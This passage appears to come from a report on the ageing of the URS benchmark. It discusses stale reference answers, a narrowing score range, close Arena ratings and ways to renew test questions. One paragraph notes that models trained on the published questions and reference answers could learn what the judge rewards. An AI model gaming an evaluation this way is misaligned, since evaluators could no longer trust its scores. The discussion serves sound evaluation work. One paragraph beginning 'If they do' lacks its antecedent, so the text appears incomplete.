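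Even a judge that predicted satisfaction perfectly could miss failures to complete the user's task. In *GAUGE*, 57.5% of the conversations that people rated at least 5 out of 7 for satisfaction had failed to complete the customer's task. Ratings of clarity and respect were no better at predicting task completion. For requests with a checkable outcome, such as working code or a correct dose, evaluators should check the outcome separately.

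### How the set ages

All the URS cases date from before March 2024. The right answer to some requests, such as what jacket to wear at 8 degrees, hardly changes over time, but the answers to others do change. One participant asked for the date of Major Snow, a point in the solar year, in the Chinese lunar calendar, and that date changes every year. Another asked for the best order to watch the Marvel films and shows, and new ones keep appearing.

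A reference answer from 2024 can therefore cause a correct, up-to-date response to be marked wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found this problem when it compared older factual benchmarks with current information. In 70% of its comparisons, the models' answers matched current facts better than they matched the stored answers. For URS, researchers could tell both the model and the judge to answer as of February 2024, or write new references for questions whose answers have changed.

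The scale also leaves less room to separate current models than it did earlier ones. When most models were worse than GPT-4, their scores could spread out below the reference's score of 8. Models that are clearly better than the reference have to fit between 8 and 10, and the judge gives only whole numbers. An old judge may also fail to detect what makes a newer model's answer better. Replacing the reference and the judge would restore some room, but researchers could compare the new scores with those from 2024 only if they also rescored some of the old models.

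The leading models are also closer together than they were. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now reach the ceiling of some tests within months, though those tests were meant to stay hard for years. In March 2026, 22 points separated the top models of four companies on Arena, which bases its ratings on people's votes. Anthropic's model led with 1,503 and OpenAI's was fourth with 1,481. On the usual Elo formula, the leader should win about 53% of direct comparisons with the fourth. Distinguishing 53% from an even split would take nearly 1,000 comparisons between those two models, and the URS annotation had about eight per pair.

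Another problem is that newer models may have been trained on the published questions (section 5 covers how to check). Wang and colleagues also released data from the scoring process. A model trained on the reference answers could learn what kind of answer the judge gives 8 points, even for requests with no single right answer.

### Renewing the questions

A set that researchers regularly update would avoid much of this ageing. A table in *ConsintBench* (2025) lists URS among the benchmarks that can't be regularly updated, and FutureX, a forecasting test, as having 500 tasks a week. The table also wrongly lists URS as not coming from real-world scenarios. ConsintBench can be updated because it draws on public discussions of more than 1,400 products, with about 200 comments on each. But it tests whether a model understands what consumers think, not whether it can answer their requests.

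A company that runs an AI tool can collect new test questions from real use every day, whereas the builders of a user-reported set have to run another survey. The tasks in CursorBench, for example, come from real sessions in the coding tool Cursor and are deliberately ambiguous, according to Epoch AI.

If they do, they should test several of the same models on both the old and the new questions, with the same judge and references prepared in the same way. Using several models reduces the risk that a single model happens to suit the new questions. Suppose the models average 7.5 on the old questions and 7.1 on the new ones. The new round is then about 0.4 points harder, so a new model's score of 7.3 on it is comparable to about 7.7 on the old questions. Each round also needs its own comparison with users' ratings, because a judge that matched people's preferences among the models of 2024 may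 not match their preferences among newer ones.
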